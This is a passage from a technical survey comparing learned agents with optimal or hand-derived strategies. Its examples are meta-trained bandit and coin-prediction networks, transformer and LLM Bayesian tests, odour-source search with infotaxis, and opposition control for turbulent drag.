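In a last experiment, Wong and Campajola halved the execution cost but kept the exact rule for the original cost. The old rule earned 0.296, while a rule recalculated for the new cost earned 0.530. They then trained PPO to add a correction to the old rule, which improved the payoff for all five seeds but closed only 2.22% of the gap between the two rules.

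## Bandit players and sequence predictors compared with Bayes-optimal agents

In the trading game, networks fell well short of the exact solution once uninformed clients placed random orders. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) uses smaller problems, on which networks nearly reach the best possible score, which makes it possible to test whether they also track the same information as the optimal strategy.

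Mikulik and colleagues used 14 tasks. In ten of them, the agent observes a sequence of random outcomes, such as flips of a biased coin, and gives probabilities for the next one. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines ("arms") with unknown payoffs. Each run lasts 20 steps and starts with a new coin or a new pair of arms, whose hidden parameters come from a fixed distribution, the prior. For each task, they trained ten LSTMs from different random starts, with layers of 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM's weights don't change during a run, so it can adapt to a new coin or pair of arms only through its memory.

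### Tallies and indices

A Bayes-optimal agent knows the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. For a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, the convenient prior is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. Beta(1,1) is uniform. After a flip $x$ (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the update and the next prediction are

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+x,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta+(1-x),\qquad P(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

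The two tallies are *sufficient statistics*, meaning that they hold everything in the past flips that matters for prediction.

A bandit player needs a pair of tallies for each arm, and choosing well is harder because each pull brings information as well as a reward. The solution is the Gittins index, whose optimality *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, covers in detail. The index of an arm is the best reward per discounted step that a player could get from that arm alone, with the freedom to stop at any time:

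$$\nu(\alpha,\beta)=\sup_{\tau}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]},$$

where $\tau$ is the stopping time. The optimal player always pulls the arm with the highest index. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value in these tasks, an arm that is known to pay 70% of the time has an index of 0.7. An untried arm with a uniform prior pays only half the time on average, but its index is about 0.76, because the player can abandon it if it does badly. So the optimal player tries it first.

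Strictly, this result applies to play that never ends. Exploring has no benefit on the last of 20 pulls, so using an index that ignores the deadline leads to slightly too much exploration near the end. Mikulik and colleagues define optimal play by a recursion that stops at step 20, but then use Gittins indices in its place. If those indices ignored the deadline, the bandit baseline was very good but not quite optimal.

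### Comparing predictions and rewards

For the prediction tasks, they fed the same observations to both agents and added up the Kullback-Leibler divergences over each run:

$$d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t^{\text{Opt}}\,\|\,\pi_t^{\text{RNN}}\big),$$

with $K=500$ runs of $T=20$ steps. The networks trained on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. On average, $d$ equals the network's excess log loss over the optimal agent. As in the trading game, the shortfall in score is therefore a behavioural distance, and only a network that always makes the optimal prediction has none.

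For the bandits, they used the difference in reward:

$$d=\left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t^{\text{Opt}}-r_t^{\text{RNN}}\big)\right|.$$

Their reason for not comparing all actions is that bandits have several optimal policies. Before the first pull of two arms with the same prior, for example, either choice is equally good. This is a fair reason, but it means that the bandit result shows only that the scores are equal. Comparing actions only where the two indices differ would have avoided the ties and given more evidence about strategy.

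By these measures, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents. All ten networks converged to much the same behaviour, though they varied somewhat early in training. The similarity also held in a modest held-out test, in which Mikulik and colleagues ran the networks for 30 steps after training them on 20. Networks without a memory, which saw only a short window of recent steps, did much worse, so the tasks require keeping track of the past.

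### Changing the order of the flips

For coins, there is a simple way to tell apart rules that score almost alike. With a uniform prior, three heads and one tail give tallies of 4 and 2, so the chance of another head is 2/3 whatever the order of the flips. A rival rule keeps a running average $m$, starting at 0.5, and moves it part of the way towards each new flip: $m\leftarrow m+\lambda(x-m)$. This rule gives more weight to recent flips, so the order matters:

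| Flips | Tallies | Running average, $\lambda=0.5$ | Running average, $\lambda=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHHT | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| HHTH | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| HTHH | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| THHH | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Over 20 predictions for coins drawn from the uniform prior, the expected squared error is 0.189 for the tallies and 0.224 for the running average with a rate of 0.5. With a rate of 0.15, the running average's error is 0.193, about 2% above the optimum. Detecting that difference from scores would take many runs, but feeding the network HHHT and then THHH takes only two, and its two predictions would differ by six percentage points if it uses this running average.

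Reordering cannot separate every pair of rules. The tallying agent could instead store its current prediction $m$ and the number of flips $n$ seen so far, and update them with

$$m\leftarrow m+\frac{x-m}{n+3},\qquad n\leftarrow n+1.$$

This is a running average whose rate shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. It gives 2/3 for all four orders and agrees with the tallies on every other sequence too. Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so both contain the same information.

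Whether this counts as a difference of mechanism depends on the purpose. The agents compute different intermediate quantities by different steps, since one adds 1 to a tally and the other divides. They also need different interventions to produce the same change. After three heads and one tail, if $n$ is reset to zero and $m$ is left alone, the next tail lowers the predicted probability of heads to 0.44 instead of 0.57. Getting the same effect in the agent that keeps tallies requires changing both of them, from 4 and 2 to 4/3 and 2/3. This difference matters to someone who wants to edit or repair the system, but not to someone asking what information about the coin the agent stores.

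### Simulating one agent with the other

Mikulik and colleagues' second test ignores such differences in format. It treats each agent as a machine with an internal state that changes with every input. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a map $\phi$ from $N$'s states to $M$'s states such that $M$ gives the same output from $\phi(s)$ as $N$ gives from $s$, and $\phi$ still maps $N$'s state to $M$'s after both receive the same input. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other. The agent with two tallies and the agent with a mean and a count are equivalent in this sense.

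For a trained network, the correspondence can only be approximate, and the map has to be learned.

1. Feed both agents the same history. In the bandit tasks, the trained network chooses the arms, and the optimal agent receives the same actions and rewards.
2. Record the network's state, which consists of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. Reduce it to its main directions of variation (its principal components), keeping as many as the optimal agent has statistics, between two and four.
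3. Train a second network, with three hidden layers, to convert one agent's states into the other's, using 500 runs.
4. On 500 new runs, measure the *state dissimilarity* $D_s$, the mean squared error of the converted states.
5. Put the converted state into the receiving agent, let it produce an output, and compare this with the original agent's output. This is the *output dissimilarity* $D_o$, which uses the two behavioural measures above.

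The test succeeds if both numbers are low in both directions, though it has no fixed threshold. After training, both were nearly negligible when the network's states were converted into the optimal agent's, so the optimal agent simulates the network well. In the opposite direction, putting the optimal agent's converted state into the network often produced noticeably wrong outputs, so the network does not always simulate the optimal agent accurately.

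Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. The sequences HTH and THH have the same tallies but may leave a network in two different states, while a map from tallies to states can give only one state for both. Training does not reward the network for merging the two states. Across runs of up to 20 flips, about two million possible histories share only 231 possible pairs of tallies.

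The procedure may also cause part of the error. When the researchers put a converted state into the network, they filled in only the two to four main components and set the others to their averages. In trained networks, those other components held 3% to 12% of the variation. If some of that variation affects the output, the network will do badly from such a state even if it normally relies on the tallies.

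### How much a learned map can show

The direction that worked is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flexible map can compute the tallies from any complete record of the flips, even if the network doesn't. Mikulik and colleagues noticed this in their bandit tasks, where even untrained networks often had a low state dissimilarity. A large random network tends to send each history to a different state, which they call a reservoir effect.

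The running average with a rate of 0.5 is an extreme case, because it stores the whole history in one number. In binary, its value is 0.01111 after HHHT and 0.11101 after THHH. The digits are the flips from latest to earliest, followed by a final 1. A sufficiently flexible map could recover the tallies exactly by counting the ones, so the state dissimilarity would be zero even though the rule isn't Bayesian.

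The output dissimilarity would detect this rule, since the rule predicts 0.47 where the optimal agent predicts 0.67. But if the map recovers the tallies well, the optimal agent's output from them is the optimal output, and $D_o$ again measures how far the network's behaviour is from optimal. So a network that behaves optimally and remembers every flip passes in this direction however it calculates its predictions. The opposite direction is more demanding, because the tallies must determine the network's state. The running average fails in that direction with any map, since HHHT and THHH have the same tallies but different averages.

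Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the test with two kinds of network that both approached the optimal reward on a two-armed bandit. An ordinary network learned from rewards alone. In the other, the memory learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and a separate part chose the actions. Both had a memory layer of 256 units followed by a narrow layer of eight. The state dissimilarities were:

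| Network and layer | Network to optimal agent | Optimal agent to network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, memory layer | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Ordinary, narrow layer | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Predictive, memory layer | 0.007 | 0.214 |
| Predictive, narrow layer | 0.018 | 0.008 |

The two networks score about equally well, but only the predictive network's narrow layer has low errors in both directions. The same network's memory layer has the highest error in the table, so the verdict depends on which layer one examines. (A squared error also depends on how widely the target states vary, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.)

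Kuo and colleagues argue that the better representation in predictive networks helps them to generalise. They trained predictive and ordinary networks on a game in which the player loses points to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening was 70% accurate, and the tiger sometimes moved. When they raised the accuracy to 80%, the predictive networks scored −15.9 and the ordinary ones −25.6. However, the ordinary networks already scored below the optimum at 70%, so this comparison doesn't show that networks with equal scores generalise differently because of their representations.

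All these tests need a task with a known optimal agent. In NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), the reviewer who recommended accepting Mikulik and colleagues' paper doubted that results on such tasks carry over to important problems.

### Transformers and language models

Later work has mostly moved from recurrent networks to transformers, the architecture behind language models, which process the whole history at each step instead of compressing it into a running state. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that small transformers reproduced exact Bayesian posteriors to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits on tasks designed to make memorisation impossible. Networks of the same capacity without attention did far worse. This extends the behavioural half of the 2020 result to transformers.

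*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter tests to bandit-playing transformers, comparing them with Thompson sampling. This strategy draws one plausible set of payoffs from the posterior and plays the arm that is best in that set. It is a good Bayesian strategy but not always the optimal one. In theory, a transformer trained to name the best arm from a record of earlier pulls should learn to do Thompson sampling, given unlimited data and capacity. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, one variant trained on records of Thompson sampling closely matched its regret, which is the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm.

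Chen and colleagues then sorted each record by reward. This leaves every arm's count and total unchanged, so it should not affect a Bayesian player. Sorting changed the transformers' action probabilities in every setting, and so did replacing the rewards with others that had the same totals. A version of the transformer that ignores order by design passed the sorting test but still failed the replacement test, so sensitivity to order was not the main problem.

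The transformers clearly fail, but it is less clear by how much. With 5,000 records, an average shift of about 0.3 times the standard deviation of the shifts gives a p-value around $10^{-100}$, even if the average shift is a fraction of a percentage point. The altered records also differ from the training data. Natural records are hardly ever in order of reward, and the replacement rewards had almost twice the usual spread around each arm's mean. The transformers evidently don't work from counts and totals alone, but they could still be close to Thompson sampling on ordinary records.

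Another test uses the *martingale property*. If future data are drawn from a Bayesian agent's own predictions, its average future prediction must equal its present one. After three heads and one tail, the present prediction is 2/3. The next is 5/7 with probability 2/3 and 4/7 with probability 1/3, which also averages to 2/3. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reported that language models violate this property in certain settings, and Chen and colleagues found violations in nearly all of their settings. Passing the test would not have proved much, because the running average also has the property at any rate $\lambda$. Its expected next step is zero when heads comes up with probability $m$.

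Failing a martingale test may also prove little about one of Chen and colleagues' variants, which predicts the best arm together with its reward. Suppose one arm gives a reward half the time, and another is equally likely to give one always or never. Half the time, a perfect predictor will predict that the second arm is best, and always with a reward of 1, because that arm is best only if it always gives a reward. Feeding these predictions back in raises the second arm's probability of being best from 0.5 to an average of 0.75, which violates the martingale property even though the predictor is perfectly Bayesian. The variant trained on Thompson sampling records doesn't have this problem, and it failed all but two of its martingale tests.

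Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, object to treating order sensitivity as a yes-or-no test of whether a model is Bayesian. They argue that what matters is how much it increases log loss, which is the same cumulative divergence that Mikulik and colleagues measured. This measure is reasonable for judging how good the predictions are, but too lenient for identifying the rule behind them, because predictions can differ visibly from the Bayesian ones while adding little loss. For example, an excess of 0.001 bits per flip allows a typical error of nearly two percentage points when the correct probability is 2/3.

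With language models, one can ask how far general training on text produces the same behaviour. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave open models sequences of coin flips and compared their predictions with a parameterised generalisation of the tally rule:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+x,\qquad\beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+(1-x).$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts old flips instead of future rewards. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives exact tallying. Starting from tallies of 1 and 1, $\gamma=0.5$ gives exactly the running average with a rate of 0.5, so both rules in the coin example belong to this family. Gupta and colleagues found that values below 1 fitted the models better, in some cases almost perfectly. But their test sequence switched halfway through from a coin with 75% heads to one with 25%. An ideal agent that expected such changes would also discount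 old flips, so the fit rules out the optimal agent for a fixed coin, not Bayesian updating in general.

The models also started with a bias towards heads, and Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviations to such priors, not to faulty updating. *BayesBench* (2026), however, found that over 100 flips of a fixed coin, models' predictions moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

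Language models have differed more from the optimal strategy in bandit tasks. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on two arms with equal chances of reward. At the settings with the least randomness, the models switched arms after only 3% to 9% of losses. A Gittins player with a uniform prior always switches if the first pull loses, because the untried arm then has the higher index. When one arm was better, the models chose it 95% to 98% of the time, so a test with one clearly better arm would have hidden most of this rigidity.

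Training on bandits improves the scores. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models with seven billion parameters reached regret comparable to that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, a rule that favours arms whose payoff is still uncertain. They were trained on 50 steps and kept this up over 300. The models trained to imitate UCB's choices matched or beat its regret in every test environment. An exact copy of UCB would have the same regret on average, so wherever the imitators beat UCB by more than sampling noise, they must be choosing differently from it.

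## Searching for an odour source: infotaxis and learned searchers

Mikulik and colleagues could compare their networks with a known optimal strategy, but nobody can calculate the optimal strategy for finding the source of a smell in turbulent air, except in very small cases. The hand-derived strategy in this section is therefore a rule of thumb, and a trained network gives an estimate of how well the optimal strategy would do.

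Turbulence breaks an odour into patches with long gaps between them, so a moth or a robot can't just follow the rising concentration. Loisy and Eloy (2022), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, studied a simplified version of the problem, which Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman introduced in 2007. The source sits in an unknown cell of a grid. At each step, the searcher moves to a neighbouring cell and either finds the source there or registers $h$ odour detections, where $h$ may be zero. This number is random, with a mean that falls with distance from the source, and it carries no information about direction. The searcher aims to reach the source in the fewest steps on average.

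The searcher knows how likely each reading is at each distance and remembers all past readings. It can therefore keep a *belief*, a map of the probability $p(x)$ that the source is in cell $x$. After each unsuccessful move, it sets the probability of its own cell to zero and updates the others by Bayes' rule:

$$p(x)\leftarrow\frac{\Pr(h\,|\,x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'}\Pr(h\,|\,x')\,p(x')}.$$

The optimal searcher would choose the move that minimizes the expected number of remaining steps. But that number depends on the whole belief, and there are too many possible beliefs to tabulate. Loisy and Eloy point out that even on a ten by ten grid with three possible readings per step, a 100-step search can lead to more beliefs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

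### Infotaxis and space-aware infotaxis

*Infotaxis* replaces the expected number of remaining steps with the entropy of the belief,

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which measures how uncertain the source's location is. For each move, the searcher works out the possible readings, the belief that would follow each one, and the average entropy of those beliefs. It then makes the move with the largest expected fall in entropy. The idea is that information arrives faster near the source, so a searcher that pursues information should end up there.

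Entropy doesn't depend on where the searcher is. If the searcher is certain that the source is ten cells to the left, the entropy is already zero, so no move can lower it and infotaxis doesn't favour going left. In less extreme cases, infotaxis makes detours to gain information that isn't worth the extra steps. Planning further ahead doesn't reliably fix this. As Loisy and Eloy increased the number of moves infotaxis planned ahead, search times usually improved at first and then levelled off or got worse.

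Their own rule, *space-aware infotaxis*, adds the distance. It minimises the expected value of

$$C=\log_2\left(D+2^{H-1}-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $D$ is the average distance to the source under the belief, counted in grid moves. The rest of the bracket is an estimate of the cost of uncertainty. A belief with entropy $H$ is about as uncertain as one spread evenly over $N=2^H$ cells, and checking $N$ cells at one step each takes $(N-1)/2$ steps on average. The bracket is thus a rough estimate of the steps remaining. The logarithm makes $C$ a concave function of the belief, a property that the true expected number of steps is known to have. Once the searcher finds the source, $C$ is zero by definition.

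Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, turned this rule into a family with one parameter:

$$C_\lambda=\log\big((1-\lambda)N+\lambda D\big).$$

The rule is infotaxis when $\lambda=0$, because only the entropy counts. With $\lambda=1$, the searcher considers only distance and greedily heads for where the source seems to be. The original formula gives $D$ twice the weight of $N$, so it corresponds to $\lambda=2/3$ apart from the constant $-\tfrac12$.

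### One decision

Suppose a searcher on a line of cells smells the source whenever it is within two cells, and never otherwise. The source is equally likely to be in any of four cells: three to the left, or four, five or six to the right.

If the searcher steps left, it will smell the source if it is on the left. This happens a quarter of the time and leaves one possible cell, two steps away. Otherwise, three cells remain, at an average distance of six. If the searcher steps right, it smells nothing in any case, and four cells remain at an average distance of four. Infotaxis goes left, because that lowers the entropy by 0.81 bits on average and stepping right doesn't lower it at all. A searcher that minimises distance goes right. For the whole family, the expected costs are

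$$\text{left: }\ \tfrac14\log(1+\lambda)+\tfrac34\log\big(3(1+\lambda)\big),\qquad \text{right: }\ \log 4.$$

Left is cheaper if $1+\lambda$ is below $4/3^{3/4}\approx1.75$, so the choice switches at $\lambda\approx0.75$.

This problem is small enough to solve exactly. Going left first takes 6 steps on average and going right first takes 6.5, so infotaxis makes the better choice here. The next table shows what happens as the left cell becomes less likely and the three cells on the right share the remaining probability equally.

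| Chance that the source is on the left | $\lambda$ at which the choice switches | Average steps, left first | Average steps, right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Infotaxis goes left in every row, and would still do so at a chance of 1%, because it always chooses a move that gives some information over one that gives none. This makes it explore too much. The original space-aware formula switches from left to right when the chance drops below about 19.5%, close to the correct 20%, though it might be less accurate for a different arrangement of cells.

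Small changes to the formula can also reverse a choice. Piro, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy heterogeneity improves collective olfactory search in 3-D turbulence*, write the cost of space-aware infotaxis as the sum of the distance and uncertainty terms, without the logarithm. Taken as written, that sum is 5.64 for left and 5.5 for right in the first row, so the searcher would go right. Anyone who compares a network with "space-aware infotaxis" therefore needs to say which formula they used.

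### The learned searcher

Loisy and Eloy trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to search one- and two-dimensional grids. The network takes the searcher's position and its belief about the source's location, and estimates how many steps remain. The searcher makes the move with the lowest expected estimate. Loisy and Eloy enlarged the network until search times stopped improving, which they call a good indication, though not a proof, that the resulting policy is optimal or nearly so.

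The table gives the approximate reductions in mean search time compared with infotaxis.

| Grid | Space-aware infotaxis | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 10–50% | 20–50% |
| Two dimensions | 5–15% | 5–10%, at most 16% |
| Three dimensions | 2–3% | Not trained |

The ranges cover different sets of tasks. Loisy and Eloy found the improvements almost identical on the tasks that both searchers attempted, and concluded that space-aware infotaxis is probably a very good approximation of the optimal policy.

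The searchers differed more in how often they failed. Every learned policy had a failure probability below one in a million. Space-aware infotaxis never failed in one dimension, but in two and three dimensions it was reliable only when the source was strong enough. With a very weak source, it spirals outwards for a while, then returns to the centre and stays trapped there. Loisy and Eloy consider this failure unimportant because an exhaustive spiral search would work for such weak sources, but it shows that the heuristic's moves are sometimes very different from good ones.

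Loisy and Eloy also plotted the paths that the searchers take when no odour ever arrives. In one dimension, the network and space-aware infotaxis both go back and forth, a little further each time, but their turning points differ. In two dimensions, the network follows a rounder spiral than space-aware infotaxis, and networks from repeated training runs take slightly different paths. Loisy and Eloy compared the paths by eye and did not report how often the two searchers choose the same move.

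### What equal search times imply about moves

As in the trading game, a searcher's average shortfall is the sum of the losses from its moves. A move's loss is the number of steps it adds to the expected search time, compared with the best move. In the last row of the first table, for example, going left adds one step. If space-aware infotaxis is nearly as fast as the optimum, its losses must be small in total. But it can still differ from an optimal searcher on many moves, because ties are common, as on the three by three grid. Without wind, the first belief in a two-dimensional search is symmetrical, so all four first moves are equally good. Two optimal searchers that broke this tie at random would choose the same first move only a quarter of the time.

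Measurement error could also hide real differences. Loisy and Eloy ran enough searches to estimate each mean to within 2%, so the difference between two means can be uncertain by almost 3%. That is not negligible when the gain over infotaxis in two dimensions is only 5–10%.

If the network was close to optimal, it is thus reasonable to infer from the equal scores that the heuristic's score is close to optimal too. Equal scores are little evidence of whether the heuristic and the network make the same moves. The claim that there is less room for improvement in higher dimensions is based, for three dimensions, on the heuristic alone.

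### A near-optimal searcher that often moves differently

Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) compared moves in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, although their near-optimal searcher came from Perseus, a planning solver, rather than a neural network. Perseus computes a policy from a known model of the problem. It collects a large sample of beliefs, 45,000 here, and repeatedly improves its estimate of how good each one is. The grid had 81 by 41 cells and a steady wind, which makes detections much more likely downwind of the source.

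The solver's policy beat every heuristic at all three source strengths tested. At the middle strength, starting 49 moves from the source, it took 39.1 more steps than the direct route, compared with 43.8 more for space-aware infotaxis and 75.5 more for infotaxis. Space-aware infotaxis therefore took about 5% more total steps than the solver's policy, and infotaxis took about 41% more.

They ran a thousand searches with the solver's near-optimal policy and, at every step, calculated which move each heuristic would have made with the same belief. Space-aware infotaxis was the most similar, but it chose the same move only a little over 50% of the time, even though its search time was within about 5% of the solver's.

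Space-aware infotaxis took about 93 steps in total, 4.7 more than the solver's policy. If it would also have disagreed with the solver on almost half the moves in its own searches, each disagreement added roughly a tenth of a step on average. Many of these disagreements were probably between moves that were equally good or nearly so, though the average would be the same if a few added many steps and the rest added none.

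This makes the 50% figure hard to interpret. Heinonen and colleagues didn't separate ties from moves that matter, and they used only beliefs from the solver's own searches. They had also computed several versions of the solver's policy but didn't report how often two versions agree. That rate would have served the same purpose as a between-seed difference.

The two policies differed more in a held-out test where the searchers kept their old odour model but the real wind was half as strong and the turbulent mixing twice as strong. The solver's policy, which had been slightly faster under the original conditions, now needed 349 extra steps and failed in 2.6% of searches. Space-aware infotaxis needed 179 extra steps and never failed.

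### Turbulence and moving sources

In these studies, each detection was an independent random draw. Real odour comes in filaments and puffs, so one detection makes another soon afterwards more likely. Heinonen and colleagues (2025) instead took the odour readings from a detailed simulation of a turbulent flow. They compared a newer planning solver, SARSOP, with the one-parameter family, for which they tried values of $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1 and reported the best for each task.

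With wind, the solver's policy generally beat the whole family, except when successive readings were strongly correlated. Without wind, the family did better at all five correlation strengths they tested, and pure infotaxis was its best member at three of them. Their explanation is that the searchers treat correlated readings as independent and so become too confident in their beliefs, which makes greedy moves less effective. Giving the solver a simple model of the correlations typically shortened its search times by 5–15%, but without wind it still did worse than the family.

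Heinonen and colleagues contrast this with Loisy and Eloy's finding that space-aware infotaxis is close to optimal without wind. The two sets of results are compatible, since Loisy and Eloy's detections were independent, but the newer results show that the finding doesn't carry over to realistic odour. They don't show how close either searcher comes to the best possible one, because the solver optimised its policy for a simpler problem. The comparison also covers only arrival times. The best $\lambda$ in each task is the one that gives the shortest searches, which need not be the one whose moves most resemble the solver's.

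A source can also move. Carbone, Piro and colleagues (2026), in *Olfactory pursuit*, gave the searcher a belief about the target's position and velocity, and chose the move that maximises

$$w\,Q_{\text{greedy}}(a)-(1-w)\,H(a).$$

Here $H(a)$ is the expected entropy after move $a$, and $Q_{\text{greedy}}(a)$ is the move's value if the target's position and velocity were known, averaged over the belief. Again, 0 is infotaxis and 1 is greedy pursuit, but $w$ and $\lambda$ are on different scales, so $w=0.9$ isn't equivalent to $\lambda=0.9$.

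When the target turned often, infotaxis was only slightly worse than a near-optimal policy from the SARSOP solver. When the target kept going in one direction for about 25 steps at a time, the blend worked best with a weight of 0.9, which improved on infotaxis by about 70%. With the best weight for each task, the blend nearly always stayed close to the SARSOP policy. In a more realistic version, where the target could move in any direction, the best weight was about 0.5, but nearby weights gave almost the same search times.

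Because of this flat region, a robot builder needn't tune the weight carefully, but a researcher can't infer a searcher's weight from its search times. Carbone and colleagues provide films of sample searches, but their measurements compare only search times. Piro and colleagues mapped paths and found that groups mixing infotactic and greedy searchers spread out more than groups that all use space-aware infotaxis, but none of their searchers was learned or near-optimal.

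### Comparing the network with the heuristic move by move

The comparison missing from Loisy and Eloy's paper would need no new training. It could go as follows.

1. Record beliefs from searches by the network and from searches by space-aware infotaxis, so that they include situations such as the trap at the centre.
2. Give each belief to both searchers and record their moves. Count mirror-image moves as the same when the belief is symmetrical.
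3. Estimate what each disagreement costs. The network already predicts the remaining steps after every move, but those predictions contain errors, so simulated searches should check them. Start one set of searches with each searcher's move and let the network play on from there.
4. Report agreement separately for moves that cost, say, less than a tenth of a step, up to one step, and more than one step. Do the same for pairs of networks trained from different random starts.
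5. Fit $\lambda$ to the network's moves, as with the exponent in the quantum rule, and test the fitted value on source strengths that played no part in the fit.

In the small example above, a network that goes left when the left cell has a 25% chance and right when it has a 10% chance must have a $\lambda$ between 0.43 and 0.75, if it belongs to the family. Testing more beliefs narrows the range, and a network whose choices require a $\lambda$ below 0.4 for one belief and above 0.8 for another doesn't belong to the family. Loisy and Eloy trained their networks for particular conditions, so the fitted value might change with the strength of the source. In that case, the networks would make the same basic trade-off as the heuristic but wouldn't keep the balance fixed.

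The remaining disagreements that affect search time are worth inspecting individually. Based on the plotted paths, one place to look is long stretches without a detection. Another likely place is beliefs with two separate clusters, because $C$ depends only on the entropy and the average distance. For example, in one case the source is equally likely to be one, two, three or four cells to the right. In another, it is equally likely to be two or three cells away on either side. Both beliefs have four equally likely cells at an average distance of 2.5, so the bracket in the formula gives 4 steps for each. With no odour to help, the best search takes 2.5 steps on average in the first case and 5.5 in the second, since the searcher may have to turn back.

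Pairs of beliefs like this could also test the mechanism. The network and space-aware infotaxis share much of it, because both use hand-written code to update the belief and look one move ahead, but they differ in how they score the beliefs that could follow. If the network's estimates are also equal for such pairs, it may be relying on entropy and average distance. If the estimates are close to 2.5 and 5.5, the network uses something about the shape of the belief that the formula leaves out, even if the two searchers usually make the same moves.

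## Reducing drag in turbulent flow: opposition control and learned controllers

Loisy and Eloy's network and the heuristic it was compared with chose moves from the same belief. But networks that control turbulent flow often take inputs that the hand-derived rule doesn't use. Since those inputs are correlated with the ones the rule uses, a network can appear to follow the rule when it doesn't.

### How opposition control works

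Fluid touching a wall sticks to it, and the friction on the wall is proportional to how steeply the fluid's speed rises with distance from the wall. In turbulent flow, vortices near the wall carry fast fluid down towards it (a *sweep*) and lift slow fluid away from it (an *ejection*). This makes the speed rise more steeply next to the wall, so turbulent flow has more friction than smooth, or laminar, flow. The vortices also create long streaks of slow and fast fluid, which become unstable, break up and produce new vortices.

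Opposition control, which Choi, Moin and Kim proposed in 1994, tries to interrupt this cycle. It senses the vertical velocity of the fluid a short distance above each point on the wall, then blows fluid out of the wall where the flow is descending and sucks fluid in where it is rising:

$$v_{\text{wall}}=-\alpha\,(v_s-\bar{v}_s).$$

Here $v_s$ is the vertical velocity at the sensing height $y_s$ directly above the point, $\bar{v}_s$ is its average over the plane at that height, and $\alpha$ is the gain, usually 1. Subtracting the average keeps the net flow through the wall at zero. The formula generalises the standard rule by leaving $\alpha$ and $y_s$ as free parameters.

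Researchers give the height in wall units:

$$y^+=\frac{y\,u_\tau}{\nu},\qquad u_\tau=\sqrt{\tau_w/\rho},$$

where $\nu$ is the fluid's kinematic viscosity, $\rho$ its density and $\tau_w$ the average friction per unit area of wall. The friction velocity $u_\tau$ also serves as the unit of speed. In water with a friction velocity of 5 centimetres per second, one wall unit is 0.02 millimetres, so $y^+=15$ is 0.3 millimetres from the wall.

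The effect of opposition control on drag depends strongly on the height at which the flow is sensed. Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues (2023), in *Drag-reduction strategies in wall-bounded turbulent flows using deep reinforcement learning*, simulated three sensing heights. Sensing at $y^+=10$ or 15 reduced drag, but sensing at 30 increased it significantly in the larger of their two channels.

### Recovering the known rule, then finding another

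In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag*, Sonoda, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained controllers in a simulated channel just large enough to sustain turbulence, then tested them in a larger one. Each controller applied the same policy at every point on the wall. The policy took as input the velocity directly above the point, at $y^+=15$, and set the blowing or suction at the wall, up to a strength of $u_\tau$. The reward was the negative of the friction.

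Sonoda and colleagues first gave the controller only $v'$, the deviation of the vertical velocity from its average, and had it multiply this by one adjustable coefficient. Training brought the coefficient close to −1, the value that earlier studies had found to be best. It was slightly more negative, probably because they capped the action. This is a useful check on the training algorithm, which can evidently find the known rule when the controller is able to represent it, but it doesn't show that a less restricted controller would learn the same rule.

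The researchers then trained networks that had a hidden layer and took $u'$, the deviation of the streamwise velocity from its mean, as an additional input. Four networks with different activation functions reduced drag in the larger channel by 27%, 31%, 35% and 35%, compared with 23% for opposition control. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 37% for the learned policies, but that figure comes from a simplified rule that the researchers wrote after inspecting the networks.

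Since there are only two inputs, a single plot can show a whole policy, with $u'$ on the horizontal axis, $v'$ on the vertical axis and colour for the action. Opposition control appears as horizontal bands that fade from blowing at the bottom to suction at the top. The networks' plots instead have regions of strong blowing and strong suction separated by a narrow border. In two plots the border slopes, so the action depends on both velocities. For the two networks that reached 35%, the border is almost vertical. These networks blow where the fluid is faster than average and suck where it is slower, almost regardless of whether it is rising or falling.

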